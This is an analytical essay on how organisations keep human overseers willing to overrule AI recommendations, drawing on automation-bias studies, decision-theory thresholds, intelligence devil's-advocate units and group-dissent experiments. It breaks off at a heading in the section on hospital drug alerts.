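# Institutional practices that keep human overseers willing to overrule AI

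## What it means to overrule an AI, and why people stop doing it

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a machine recommends or acts and a person can stop it. For example, a lecturer might be checking exam answers that an AI system has graded. The system gave one student no points because of an answer the lecturer thinks is right, though its wording differs from the model solution. Changing the grade means writing a justification, and dozens of answers are still waiting. A colleague may ask the lecturer to explain a mistaken change, but probably nobody will notice if the lecturer leaves a wrong grade alone.

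Many organisations depend on people to oversee AI, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight for high-risk uses. This oversight protects people only if overseers sometimes overrule the AI, and those who did so in their first week may have stopped by their second year. To prevent this, some organisations appoint a person to argue the other side, audit past decisions or reward staff who rightly disagree with the AI. Others plant deliberate errors in the work or make staff practise without the AI.

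The lecturer is an *overseer*, a person with the authority to accept, change or reject a machine's recommendation or action. An *override*, or overruling, is an overseer's decision that departs from what the machine recommended. A *correct override* turns out better than following the machine would have, and a *harmful override* turns out worse. *Over-reliance* means following the machine when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Automation bias*, a narrower term than over-reliance, is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence available to the person shows it is wrong. A lecturer who sees only the grade and not the student's answer may over-rely on the machine without having this bias.

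### What a useful override requires

Overseers need more than a reject button to overrule an AI. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers can reduce risk only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that an intervention must be feasible at that moment, given the effort and time it takes. To overrule a recommendation, then, an overseer needs authority, the ability to see the error, willingness to act, and time.

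Overseers can have authority in name only. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's input by default. The ability to see an error depends on expertise and on what the screen shows. A person with both authority and ability may still be unwilling to overrule the AI. The lecturer sees the mistake and could fix it, but lets it stand because objecting would leave them worse off than staying silent. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance as one way employers weaken this willingness.

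Time is the easiest to measure. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science a task much like the lecturer's. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

An override needs all four conditions. A formal right to overrule provides only authority, and a training course mostly improves the ability to see errors. Neither helps much if the overseer has only 15 seconds to decide or expects trouble for disagreeing.

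### How much doubt is enough

Overseers are rarely certain, so they need some idea of how much doubt justifies an override. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong, *M* the cost of leaving an error in place and *F* the cost of rejecting a right answer. Accepting the recommendation has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Overruling it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Overruling is the cheaper choice when

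*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The rule is standard decision theory. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on donor kidney allocation, derives a threshold of the same form for deciding whether to keep a kidney in the normal allocation sequence.

Suppose that a missed error does 9 units of harm and a wrongly rejected answer does 1. An overseer should then overrule the machine whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the overseer thinks that chance is 30%, accepting the answer has an expected harm of 2.7 and overruling it 0.7, so the overseer should overrule. Yet the machine will have been right in seven out of ten such cases. When missed errors are much more harmful than wrongly rejected answers, a sensible policy produces many overrides that turn out to be harmful, and an organisation that treats each of them as a blunder punishes overseers for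 following that policy.

The rule assumes that rejecting a wrong recommendation corrects the error, but the overseer must often supply another answer, which may also be wrong. If the replacement is right only half the time, the effective value of *M* halves and the threshold in this example rises to about 18%.

The larger difficulty is that the overseer does not personally bear *M* and *F*. An employee instead faces reprimands, awkward meetings, lost bonuses or lawsuits. Suppose the overseer's penalty is 1 for a wrong acceptance, since the machine made the same mistake and shares the blame, and 4 for a wrong override, since the overseer stood alone. The overseer's threshold for overriding is then 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Whenever the chance of error lies between 10% and 80%, the organisation would gain from an override but the overseer would lose by making one, so even a perfectly alert and rational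 employee will keep quiet. At a 50% chance of error, for example, accepting has an expected loss of 4.5 for the organisation and 0.5 for the overseer, while overriding has an expected loss of 0.5 for the organisation and 2 for the overseer.

The penalties of 1 and 4 are invented, but there is evidence of a real imbalance. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Participants sided with the patient about 56% of the time when the story mentioned no AI, and half the time when the AI had missed the bleed too. They did so nearly three quarters of the time when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, although the medical mistake was the same. By contrast,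 when a radiologist goes along with a false alarm, the burden falls mostly on the patient, who has to undergo further tests.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later study of 282 mock jurors, in which members of the same research team varied how the radiologist worked. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and wrongly saw no bleed. Only 53% did so when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Grayson Baird, a co-author, said of radiologists and AI that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Mock jurors reading a short story are a weak guide to what courts would do, and the experiments don't establish whether the true ratio of penalties is 4 to 1 or much lower. But they suggest that an employer can change the ratio by changing the order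 of work.

Penalties can also make people overrule an AI too often. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who follows the AI whenever their own confidence falls below some cut-off. If nobody can see who relied on the AI, the best cut-off is the AI's accuracy. A worker who expects to be penalized for visibly relying on the AI will reject some advice that would have improved the result. Expecting a reward instead leads the worker to accept some advice that makes the result worse.

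Even without any blame, the effort of checking can be enough to make over-reliance rational, as *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows. In its model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task independently, which takes effort *e*. A right answer earns *r* and a wrong one loses *c*. The person does best to accept whenever the AI's chance of being right is at least the person's own chance minus *e*/(*r* + *c*). If *r* and *c* are both 1 and *e* is 0.2, the AI can be up to ten percentage points less accurate than the person, so someone who would be right 85% of the time will accept the answer of an AI that is right 76% of the time.

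In a study of 180 people classifying distorted images, Holstein and colleagues then tested bonuses for independent work. A bonus paid only when the AI had low confidence reduced over-reliance and improved results. A flat bonus on every case led people to sacrifice accuracy to earn it.

### Why the override rate says little

A manager who wants to know whether overseers still exercise judgement will probably look first at the *override rate*, the share of recommendations they depart from, rightly or wrongly. This rate is hard to interpret, even though it is easy to calculate.

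A hypothetical reviewer catches 60% of the machine's errors and wrongly rejects 4% of its right answers. If the machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, the reviewer catches 30 errors and rejects 38 right answers, which makes 68 overrides. If the supplier then improves the machine so that only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer catches 6 errors and rejects about 40 right answers, which makes about 46 overrides. The table also shows results for a careless colleague who rejects 68 recommendations at random, with *M* = 9 and *F* = 1 used to value all the results.

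| Reviewer | Machine errors per 1,000 | Overrides | Correct | Harmful | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 50 | 68 | 30 | 38 | 232 |
| Same person, better machine | 10 | about 46 | 6 | about 40 | about 14 |
| Random rejection | 50 | 68 | about 3 | about 65 | about −34 |

The skilled reviewer and the careless one have the same override rate, 6.8%, but the skilled one saves the organisation a good deal of money and the careless one loses it money. The skilled reviewer also looks worse with the better machine, because the share of their overrides that are correct drops from 44% to 13% even though their ability has not changed. A manager who looks only at that share might tell the reviewer to stop interfering while the overrides are still worth slightly more than they cost. If the machine made fewer than about 7 errors per 1,000, the overrides would cost more than they save, and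 the reviewer should then demand stronger evidence before overruling it.

The personal penalties from the earlier example make this reviewer's position worse. With the original machine, a reviewer who accepted everything would make 50 wrong acceptances and incur a personal penalty of 50. A reviewer who does the job properly makes 20 wrong acceptances and 38 wrong overrides, for a personal penalty of 172. Doing the job properly saves the organisation 232 but leaves the reviewer 122 worse off.

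People can also overrule AI too readily. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis, fake-video detection and predictions of rearrest. When people initially disagreed with correct AI advice, they adopted it in only 34% of cases. When they disagreed with wrong advice, they kept their own right answer in 80% of cases. People disagreed with correct advice in 21% of all cases and with wrong advice in 13%, so they made roughly 14 harmful overrides and 10 correct ones per 100 cases. Simply urging them to overrule more often would probably have done harm, because their main weakness was telling good advice from bad.

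These figures come largely from experiments in which people formed their own view of the case and had no manager to answer to. People readily contradicted a machine under those conditions, so when they don't contradict one at work, the workplace is probably much of the reason.

### Automation bias in one recent experiment

Some experts over-rely on AI even when they have nothing to fear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Just over half of the experts had more than 15 years' experience. Each expert judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a cut-off that matters for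 genetic testing of the tumour. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half of the images and clearly off on the rest.

The second round produced 560 assisted judgements. In 67 of them, the experts crossed the cut-off to agree with the AI, correcting an earlier mistake 29 times and abandoning a right answer for a wrong one 38 times. Those 38 cases, about 7% of all assisted judgements, are the study's measure of automation bias. The countdown did not change their number (19 with it and 19 without), but it increased their average distance from the true percentage from 19 points to 28. The AI still improved the experts' estimates overall, cutting the average error on untimed images from 13.6 to 11.7 points.

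The 7% understates the danger when a recommendation is wrong, because its denominator includes all the cases in which the AI was right. But part of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency. Experts who repeat a difficult visual estimate after two weeks will change some answers anyway, and there was no second round without the AI for comparison.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with a different design and a far larger effect, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment measured accuracy on wrong suggestions after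 a run of correct ones, which is closer to the position of an overseer whose AI has been reliable for months. But the suggestions were simulated and wrong ones were common, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a real clinic.

### Losing the practice that oversight needs

Both experiments tested people who had learned their trade largely by doing it themselves. An organisation that has automated the work for years cannot count on having such people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch for failures and step in, but the routine work kept them skilled. Physical skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. When operators do have to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so they need more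 skill than usual after losing some of it through lack of practice.

Bainbridge cites laboratory research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the organisation installed the machine because it decides better than the operator, the operator also has no sound basis for judging which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most successful systems, those that rarely need a human, may therefore need the most spending on human training.

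Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, turn this argument into an economic model. The better an automated checker is, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so a cost-minimising organisation pays for less practice. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and the one with the weakest detects 86.8%. When the checker first fails, the first organisation, which has kept up no routine practice, detects 21.5% of errors and the second detects 75.0%. These figures come from assumptions about learning and forgetting, but measurements from colonoscopy and aviation also show weaker unaided performance after routine automation.

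In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human involvement. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly through approval fatigue, in which overseers gradually stop reading each request and approve by habit. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns other kinds of automation or short-term use of AI.

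Gan and Gan distinguish reviewers who defer to the machine from reviewers who have lost the skill to check it. Both leave the same record of accepted errors, but they need different remedies. More practice will do little for a reviewer who sees an error but expects punishment for saying so, and protecting reviewers from punishment will do little to restore a lost skill. One way to tell the two apart is to give them the same cases with the machine switched off. The deferential reviewer should find errors that the out-of-practice one will still miss.

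## Military intelligence: the appointed devil's advocate

Employees who expect trouble for disagreeing may speak more freely when disagreeing is their job. That is the reasoning behind the *devil's advocate*, a person or unit appointed to argue against the prevailing view, whatever their own opinion. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in the sixteenth century created an office to argue against candidates for sainthood. Israeli military intelligence has had a devil's advocate since 1974. American intelligence officials considered creating one at about the same time but never did.

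In military intelligence, human analysts write an assessment, and a general or minister decides whether to act on it. Like the overseer of an AI, the decision-maker has the authority to reject the assessment but seldom has time to redo the work behind it. Intelligence services are therefore a reasonable place to study whether an appointed critic can get such a person to reconsider. This history involves almost no machines, though, and people may respond differently when the assessment being challenged comes from one.

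### Israel's review department

Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, failed to predict Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel on 6 October 1973. The Agranat Commission investigated the failure, and on its recommendation the army set up a devil's advocate unit (The Cipher Brief, *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*). Three former intelligence officials, David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, tell the unit's story in *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate", 2023), published by the army publisher Maarachot. Sternberg once headed the unit, and Matza headed a similar one in Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service.

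In March 1984 the office of Aman's chief ordered the creation of a full department. Its staff look for weaknesses in the assessments of Aman's research division and write papers that argue for a different reading. The department's head answers to the chief of Aman, who also hears from the head of the research division and can weigh their views. Israelis often call the department *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

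According to INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), Kobi Michael's review of the book, analysts often state their main claim too vaguely or run several claims together, so the critic must work out what the research division believes before challenging it. The department's founding idea, to "shock, upset, shake, and destabilize", also damages its relations with the division over time. A critic on bad terms with the analysts may no longer know what is said in the meetings where an assessment takes shape. The critic's paper may then come late or overlook something the analysts have already considered, which gives them a fair reason to dismiss it.

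The book's list of archive documents records one such exchange. On 22 October 1984, the year it was founded, the department sent out a paper warning against courses of action Aman had been discussing. Six days later the assistant chief for research replied with a document titled "Proportions".

The department is also much smaller than the division it checks. Its staff cannot read everything the analysts read or match their specialist knowledge, and the growth of digital information has widened the gap. According to INSS, the three former officials also think the department's staff are falling behind in technical skill while the service puts more trust in "quantification and automation". Many AI overseers are in a similar position, working in small teams to check a fast-growing stream of machine-processed material.

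They think the chief of Aman matters most, and find that the department is more effective when the chief trusts its head. They base this judgement on interviews and documents, not a measured correlation, but it fits the department's history of repeated reorganisation under different chiefs. Attempts to establish the practice in Shin Bet and in Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, largely failed. In their introduction for Maarachot, the three concede that many people, including heads of the research bodies, doubt the department's value. They also think that most of the questioning should come from the people with authority and responsibility for the assessments. But they insist on a separate department, because people protect their egos and cannot be relied on to find their own blind spots.

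It is hard to tell whether the department has improved Israel's assessments. Its former officials argue that its purpose is to make analysts compete over interpretation and expose their assumptions, so counting its right and wrong forecasts misses the point. This argument has some merit, because some forecasts are hard to score. In July 2011, early in the Syrian uprising, the department forecast that President Bashar al-Assad had chosen reform and would survive the crisis. Assad did survive for another thirteen years, but by fighting a civil war rather than by reforming, so it is unclear whether the forecast should count as right. But if nobody can score the department's work, it has only its reputation to protect it when a new chief arrives.

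The Dutch military intelligence service has had a devil's advocate since 2008. Alexander Claver, who holds the post, describes it in an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank. The office reports directly to the service's director, has full access to information, and discusses its findings with the analysts to help them learn. Relations still suffered when it moved from reviewing papers to assessing how departments worked, because some of them then saw it as an arm of management. Claver says steady support from senior leaders has kept the office going. It now examines data, models and algorithms as well as written assessments, since a reviewer who reads only the final text cannot tell whether the software behind it has gone wrong. Claver's account is favourable, as one might expect from the office's head, and includes no figures on how often a review changed an assessment.

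### The warnings of September 2023

In the autumn of 2023, the Israeli department faced the kind of case it was created for. The prevailing assessment was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. On 7 October, Hamas attacked southern Israel and took the country by surprise.

The department's head had disputed that assessment four times in the preceding weeks, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12. Papers the officer wrote on 21 and 26 September went to senior military and political decision-makers. The officer also spoke at an annual strategic assessment session on 26 September and at a discussion attended by the chief of Aman the next day. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were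 moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. Israel was still unprepared when Hamas attacked ten days later.

This account rests on a letter that the officer wrote on 3 December, eight weeks after the attack. Anyone in that position would want to show that the department had done its job, and hindsight may have made the officer remember the argument as sharper than it was. But the letter gives dates and describes papers whose many readers could have contradicted it. Even if the letter is accurate, the argument it describes identified only a motive for Hamas and a rough time, "soon", and did not predict a mass invasion on a particular day.

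Other people had more specific warnings. Hanauer and Connell (2024) examined the failure in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre. They found that junior analysts and border sentries, many of them women, had repeatedly reported preparations for a large attack. One sergeant wrote to senior intelligence officers in late September or early October that Hamas had practised its invasion plan and had forces able to carry it out. A lieutenant colonel answered warnings from the sergeant with "It sounds imaginary to me." Hanauer and Connell blame a rigid hierarchy and the lack of any formal process for bringing such dissent into the official assessment.

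In February 2025 the army published the findings of its internal review (Roll, 2025, *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*). The review concluded that the army had misjudged Hamas's intentions and capabilities for years. If the letter is accurate, that misjudgement persisted despite direct criticism from a department created to prevent such mistakes. The Cipher Brief argues that Israeli intelligence had no effective process for questioning its assumptions, even though the department existed.

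An organisation can thus produce dissent without acting on it. In September 2023 Israel had an appointed critic, whose warnings reportedly reached the top of the system, and sincere dissenters, whose superiors dismissed them. Neither could compel anyone to act. The officer's letter describes papers that many people received, but it describes no duty for any of them to reply, test the argument or take precautions while it remained unresolved.

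The leadership could have thought the department's head was very probably wrong and still had good reason to reinforce the border. The threshold rule for overrides applies to precautions too. If being caught unprepared were 99 times as bad as a needless alert, a precaution would make sense once the chance of attack exceeded 1%. That ratio is invented, and alerts would become a heavy burden if every paper that raised a concern triggered one. But discussing whether Hamas *is* deterred can lead people to pick the likelier answer, which may be the wrong basis for a decision when one mistake is so much worse than the other.

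### The American proposal that went nowhere

The 1973 war embarrassed American intelligence too. On the morning it began, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) advised in a bulletin that neither side seemed bent on starting hostilities. William Colby, who had become Director of Central Intelligence a month earlier, told Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, that the agencies needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". Colby's staff thought everyone wanted such a mechanism and expected disagreement over the details.

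In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, had a staff member play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and by November the staff had tried the role three times. Meanwhile the Product Review Division, which examined the quality of finished intelligence, worked on a formal proposal. Its staff interviewed current and former managers of analysis, along with the national intelligence officers, who oversaw the government's main estimates. The division reasoned that the idea could not succeed without these people, even though a devil's advocate would attack their work.

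Most of them disliked it. They argued that analysts should work out disagreements early, among themselves, and that many papers had deadlines too tight for a formal challenge. Some objected that the role was artificial, and that because everyone knows the advocate is acting, the advocate drifts towards ever more extreme positions. One officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second view that the analysts had no reason to think correct, other than worry about it. George Carver, who led the national intelligence officers, thought the practice would confuse policymakers. In a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy", he added that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it would be rash to assume they always are.

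The objection about the reader is serious, because saying only that the opposite might be true doesn't help anyone decide. Richard Shryock, the head of the Product Review Division, answered that the critic should mainly help the analysts, by reminding them of what they might have overlooked or suppressed, and need not present a rival conclusion to policymakers. Shryock wanted an outsider who did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read every scrap of daily intelligence, and who would contribute a different perspective rather than more knowledge.

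The November 1974 proposal listed options ranging from an occasional challenger to a new office as large as the national intelligence officers' organisation. Its writers noted that managers were generally most willing to accept the options least likely to have any real effect. An organisation that lets people choose their own reviewer should probably expect them to prefer an ineffective one.

In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise. The head of the national intelligence officers would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate for selected papers, normally those that were unusually important, were clearly controversial, or would do great damage if wrong. The advocate would follow a paper from start to finish and gather the views of other dissenters. If a mistake could seriously harm the country, Colby or the board of agency heads would receive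 a written report on the dispute. This is a sensible way to use a scarce critic, since it directs the effort to papers where a missed error would do the most harm.

There is no record that Colby ever decided on the proposal. The managers' objections contributed to the outcome, and many of them believed that the existing system of national intelligence officers could handle dissent if it were run properly. The idea returned in various forms over the following years, but a lasting unit of this kind came only after another disaster, the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days after the attacks, George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, commissioned a "Red Cell" at the CIA to write deliberately unconventional papers, and it was in place within days. The Defense Intelligence Agency also created a devil's advocate post.

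### Analytic standards

The US Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, after the attacks of 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons. The act made the new Director of National Intelligence responsible for encouraging sound analytic methods and for alternative analysis, which it also calls "red team analysis". A 2007 directive, ICD 203, turned these duties into standards for every intelligence agency. Analysts must explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption and, where appropriate, analyse alternatives, but they need not appoint anyone to disagree.

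In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025), Kevin Riehle, a former American intelligence official, describes how the agencies check compliance with analytic standards. Each year, a group under the Director of National Intelligence draws a random sample of papers. Two graders separately score each paper from 0 to 3 on each standard, then agree on a score, and a third grader reviews it. They grade every standard except accuracy, because accuracy is so hard to judge.

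An earlier British exercise shows why. In 1951 officials reviewed 36 assessments of communist intentions by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produced the government's main intelligence judgements. They counted 25 as correct, 3 as incorrect and 8 as "not yet proved incorrect". But the officials admitted that they had worded some judgements so cautiously that almost any outcome would have fitted. The committee had also missed two of the period's biggest events, the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the North Korean invasion of the South.

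Some evidence suggests that American papers now follow the standards more closely. In 2010 Robert Cardillo, then in charge of analysis at the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported steady improvement in its grades. Riehle finds no firm answer on whether the judgements in the papers became more accurate. Critics warn that graders may apply the standards mechanically, that different graders can give the same paper very different scores, and that the scores do not validly measure rigour. An employer who wants staff to question an AI faces a similar risk with forms, because staff can fill in a field for "alternatives considered" without seriously considering any.

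Riehle also describes reviving a neglected evaluation programme for counterintelligence analysts in the Department of Defense in 2011–2012. It produced useful data but did not last long after Riehle left the post. Israel's department has outlasted many chiefs, but its influence has depended on who they were. A written standard doesn't remove this dependence if nobody in charge cares about the results.

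### Does role-played dissent work?

The American managers who called the role artificial were guessing, but the psychologist Charlan Nemeth later tested their claim at Berkeley. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth describes two experiments comparing a devil's advocate with *sincere dissent*, in which the dissenter holds the minority view.

In the first, which began in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation in a personal injury case, choosing among eight ranges from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Everyone favoured a low sum. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but had been written beforehand. In some groups, all the messages agreed with the participant. In others, one person argued for high compensation, either as a sincere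 opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with identical wording in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the view they already held. They had heard the opposing case as a formality and seem to have used it to reassure themselves.

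One possible explanation was that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers therefore tested three versions of the role in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), in which the advocate's own opinion was unknown, known to oppose the assigned argument, or known to match it. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice of the experimenters typing the same script each time. Each participant then proposed as many solutions as possible. Sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. The three versions of the devil's advocate did not differ significantly in the number or quality of solutions.

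In the most telling version, everyone knew that the advocate believed the argument, and the advocate's words were identical to the sincere dissenter's. The only difference was that somebody had asked the advocate to play the part, and that removed the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a role because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

The head of the Israeli department was in almost exactly this position in September 2023. According to the letter, the head believed the argument, but making such arguments was also part of the job, so a listener could easily have thought that the department was doing what it always does. This is speculation, and the sergeant's case is a reason for caution, because sincerity did not help a junior soldier facing a sceptical lieutenant colonel. Nemeth's groups also had no ranks or careers to consider, and their members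 had not known each other long. The experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and having more ideas does not guarantee a better decision.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers from business and public organisations, who worked in groups of three. In some groups, everyone preferred the same option at the start, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option.

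The devil's advocate has some evidence in its favour as well. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied why groups keep putting money into a losing course of action. They also used groups of three, some with mixed opinions and some without, and assigned a devil's advocate to some of each. Groups that had both mixed opinions and a devil's advocate became less inclined to persist. The formal role may have made it easier for a member who already had doubts to press them, but the experimenters did not show this. Persisting with a failing plan also differs somewhat from accepting a wrong recommendation.

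A larger body of older research compared devil's advocacy with a weaker alternative, in which experts gave advice and nobody challenged it. Valacich and Schwenk review this research in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* and report that groups performed better with a devil's advocate. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, because a role-played critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. Overseers who simply receive a recommendation from an AI are more like the groups that got unchallenged expert advice, so an appointed critic may be worth having where no sincere dissenter is available.

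In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth also describes a more demanding version of the role. After staff at one investment company decide to buy a stock, they must spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about them. Nemeth considers this close to sincere dissent because the writers have to think the case through. This version has not been tested experimentally in the same way, and few overseers could spend several days on one recommendation.

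### Language models in the role

A language model can write a counterargument in seconds and has no career to lose, but an early experiment shows one difficulty with using it as a devil's advocate. In *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Without help, people could sort about 80% correctly. Some participants had help from an AI that was right 90% of the time, and others from one that was right 65% of the time. After the participant's first answer, the AI either recommended a category, showed evidence for and against every category, or acted as devil's advocate by highlighting words that counted against the participant's choice.

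With the weaker AI, the devil's advocate's constant criticism reduced over-reliance, meaning acceptance of bad advice, compared with plain recommendations. Participants who saw evidence on all sides did best with this AI, significantly better than those with the devil's advocate. With the stronger AI, the devil's advocate increased under-reliance, meaning rejection of good advice, and lowered accuracy.

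Over-reliance may have dropped partly because the devil's advocate never showed its own recommendation outright, so participants had less to follow. It also challenged the person's first answer, even when the AI agreed with it, whereas a critic meant to support overruling would challenge the AI's answer. The AI was a text classifier that highlighted words and could not construct an argument, so the experiment is now a limited guide to current systems.

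Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to challenge the emerging consensus in group discussions. They put 48 people into 12 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus, and the instructions gave the junior reasons to prefer a bolder choice. The groups discussed which employee to promote and which company to hire, once without the AI and once with it. When the AI took part, it summarised the group's emerging view and posted a polite counterargument after roughly every eight messages.

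Satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the outcome from 5.31 to 5.89. The juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose most, from 4.08 to 4.96. But the juniors did not feel significantly safer about speaking up, and still felt far less safe than the seniors did. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the decisions improved. It also did not include an AI recommendation to overrule. At most, it suggests that groups will tolerate a machine that regularly interrupts to disagree during a 20-minute task.

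*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, describes a variant that starts from real disagreement. A junior member privately sends an objection to the language model, which rewords it and posts it to the group as its own. This protects the junior member from the seniors' displeasure, but it also hides the fact that someone in the group believes the objection. Nemeth's experiments suggest that this belief is much of what makes dissent effective. The paper presents a design without an experiment, so nobody yet knows whether the protection is worth making the dissent potentially less effective. The designers also recognise that the system could amplify an objection that is wrong.

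### Appointing a critic for an AI's recommendations

A critic of an AI would have some advantages over the Israeli department. An AI's recommendation is usually specific, such as a grade or a diagnosis, so the critic doesn't have to guess what it means. The AI does not take offence, although the team that built or bought it might. In many jobs the right answer becomes known within days or months, so an employer can check how often the critic was right.

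However, the critic would have to choose its targets. In the earlier example, an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and the threshold for overruling is a 10% chance of error. If the critic objects to all 1,000, the chance of error after an objection is still 5%, so the overseer does best to ignore the objection unless its argument is persuasive in itself. Overseers rarely have time to read 1,000 arguments to find the persuasive ones. If the critic chooses its targets as well as the skilled reviewer in that example, 44% of its objections concern real errors, and the overseer should take each one seriously.

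Such a critic is closer to a sincere dissenter than to someone who argues against everything regardless of belief. A human critic needs to be free to say "I have no objection" without seeming idle. If the critic is a language model, it needs to be tested on past cases with known answers before anyone relies on it, and it needs to make different mistakes from the AI it criticises. Shryock wanted a challenger without the analysts' preconceptions, and a second copy of the same model would probably not meet that requirement.

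Even a well-chosen objection can be ignored, as in September 2023, when the objection reportedly reached the right people and changed nothing. An employer could require that an objection to a high-stakes recommendation put it on hold until a named overseer either overrules the AI or writes down why the objection fails. This rule would delay decisions, and overseers might learn to reject objections with a stock phrase, just as analysts can treat considering alternatives as a formality. To detect this, the employer could track how many objections led to an override and how many of the rejected ones turned out to be right. A human critic would also need protection from the colleagues whose system they keep criticising.

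## Hospital drug alerts: auditing why doctors override

When a doctor orders a drug that might harm the patient, the hospital's prescribing software shows a warning. To proceed, the doctor must change the order or dismiss the warning, often by giving a reason. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. Unlike many overseers of AI, they are willing to overrule the software, so their record shows whether willingness alone leads to good decisions.

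Most prescribing software applies rules that people wrote, such as a list of drugs that are dangerous together, instead of learning from data. This makes its mistakes easier to trace than a modern AI's. Researchers have checked thousands of overrides against patients' records, and an employer could still adapt their methods to audit decisions about an AI's recommendations.

### How a doctor dismisses a warning

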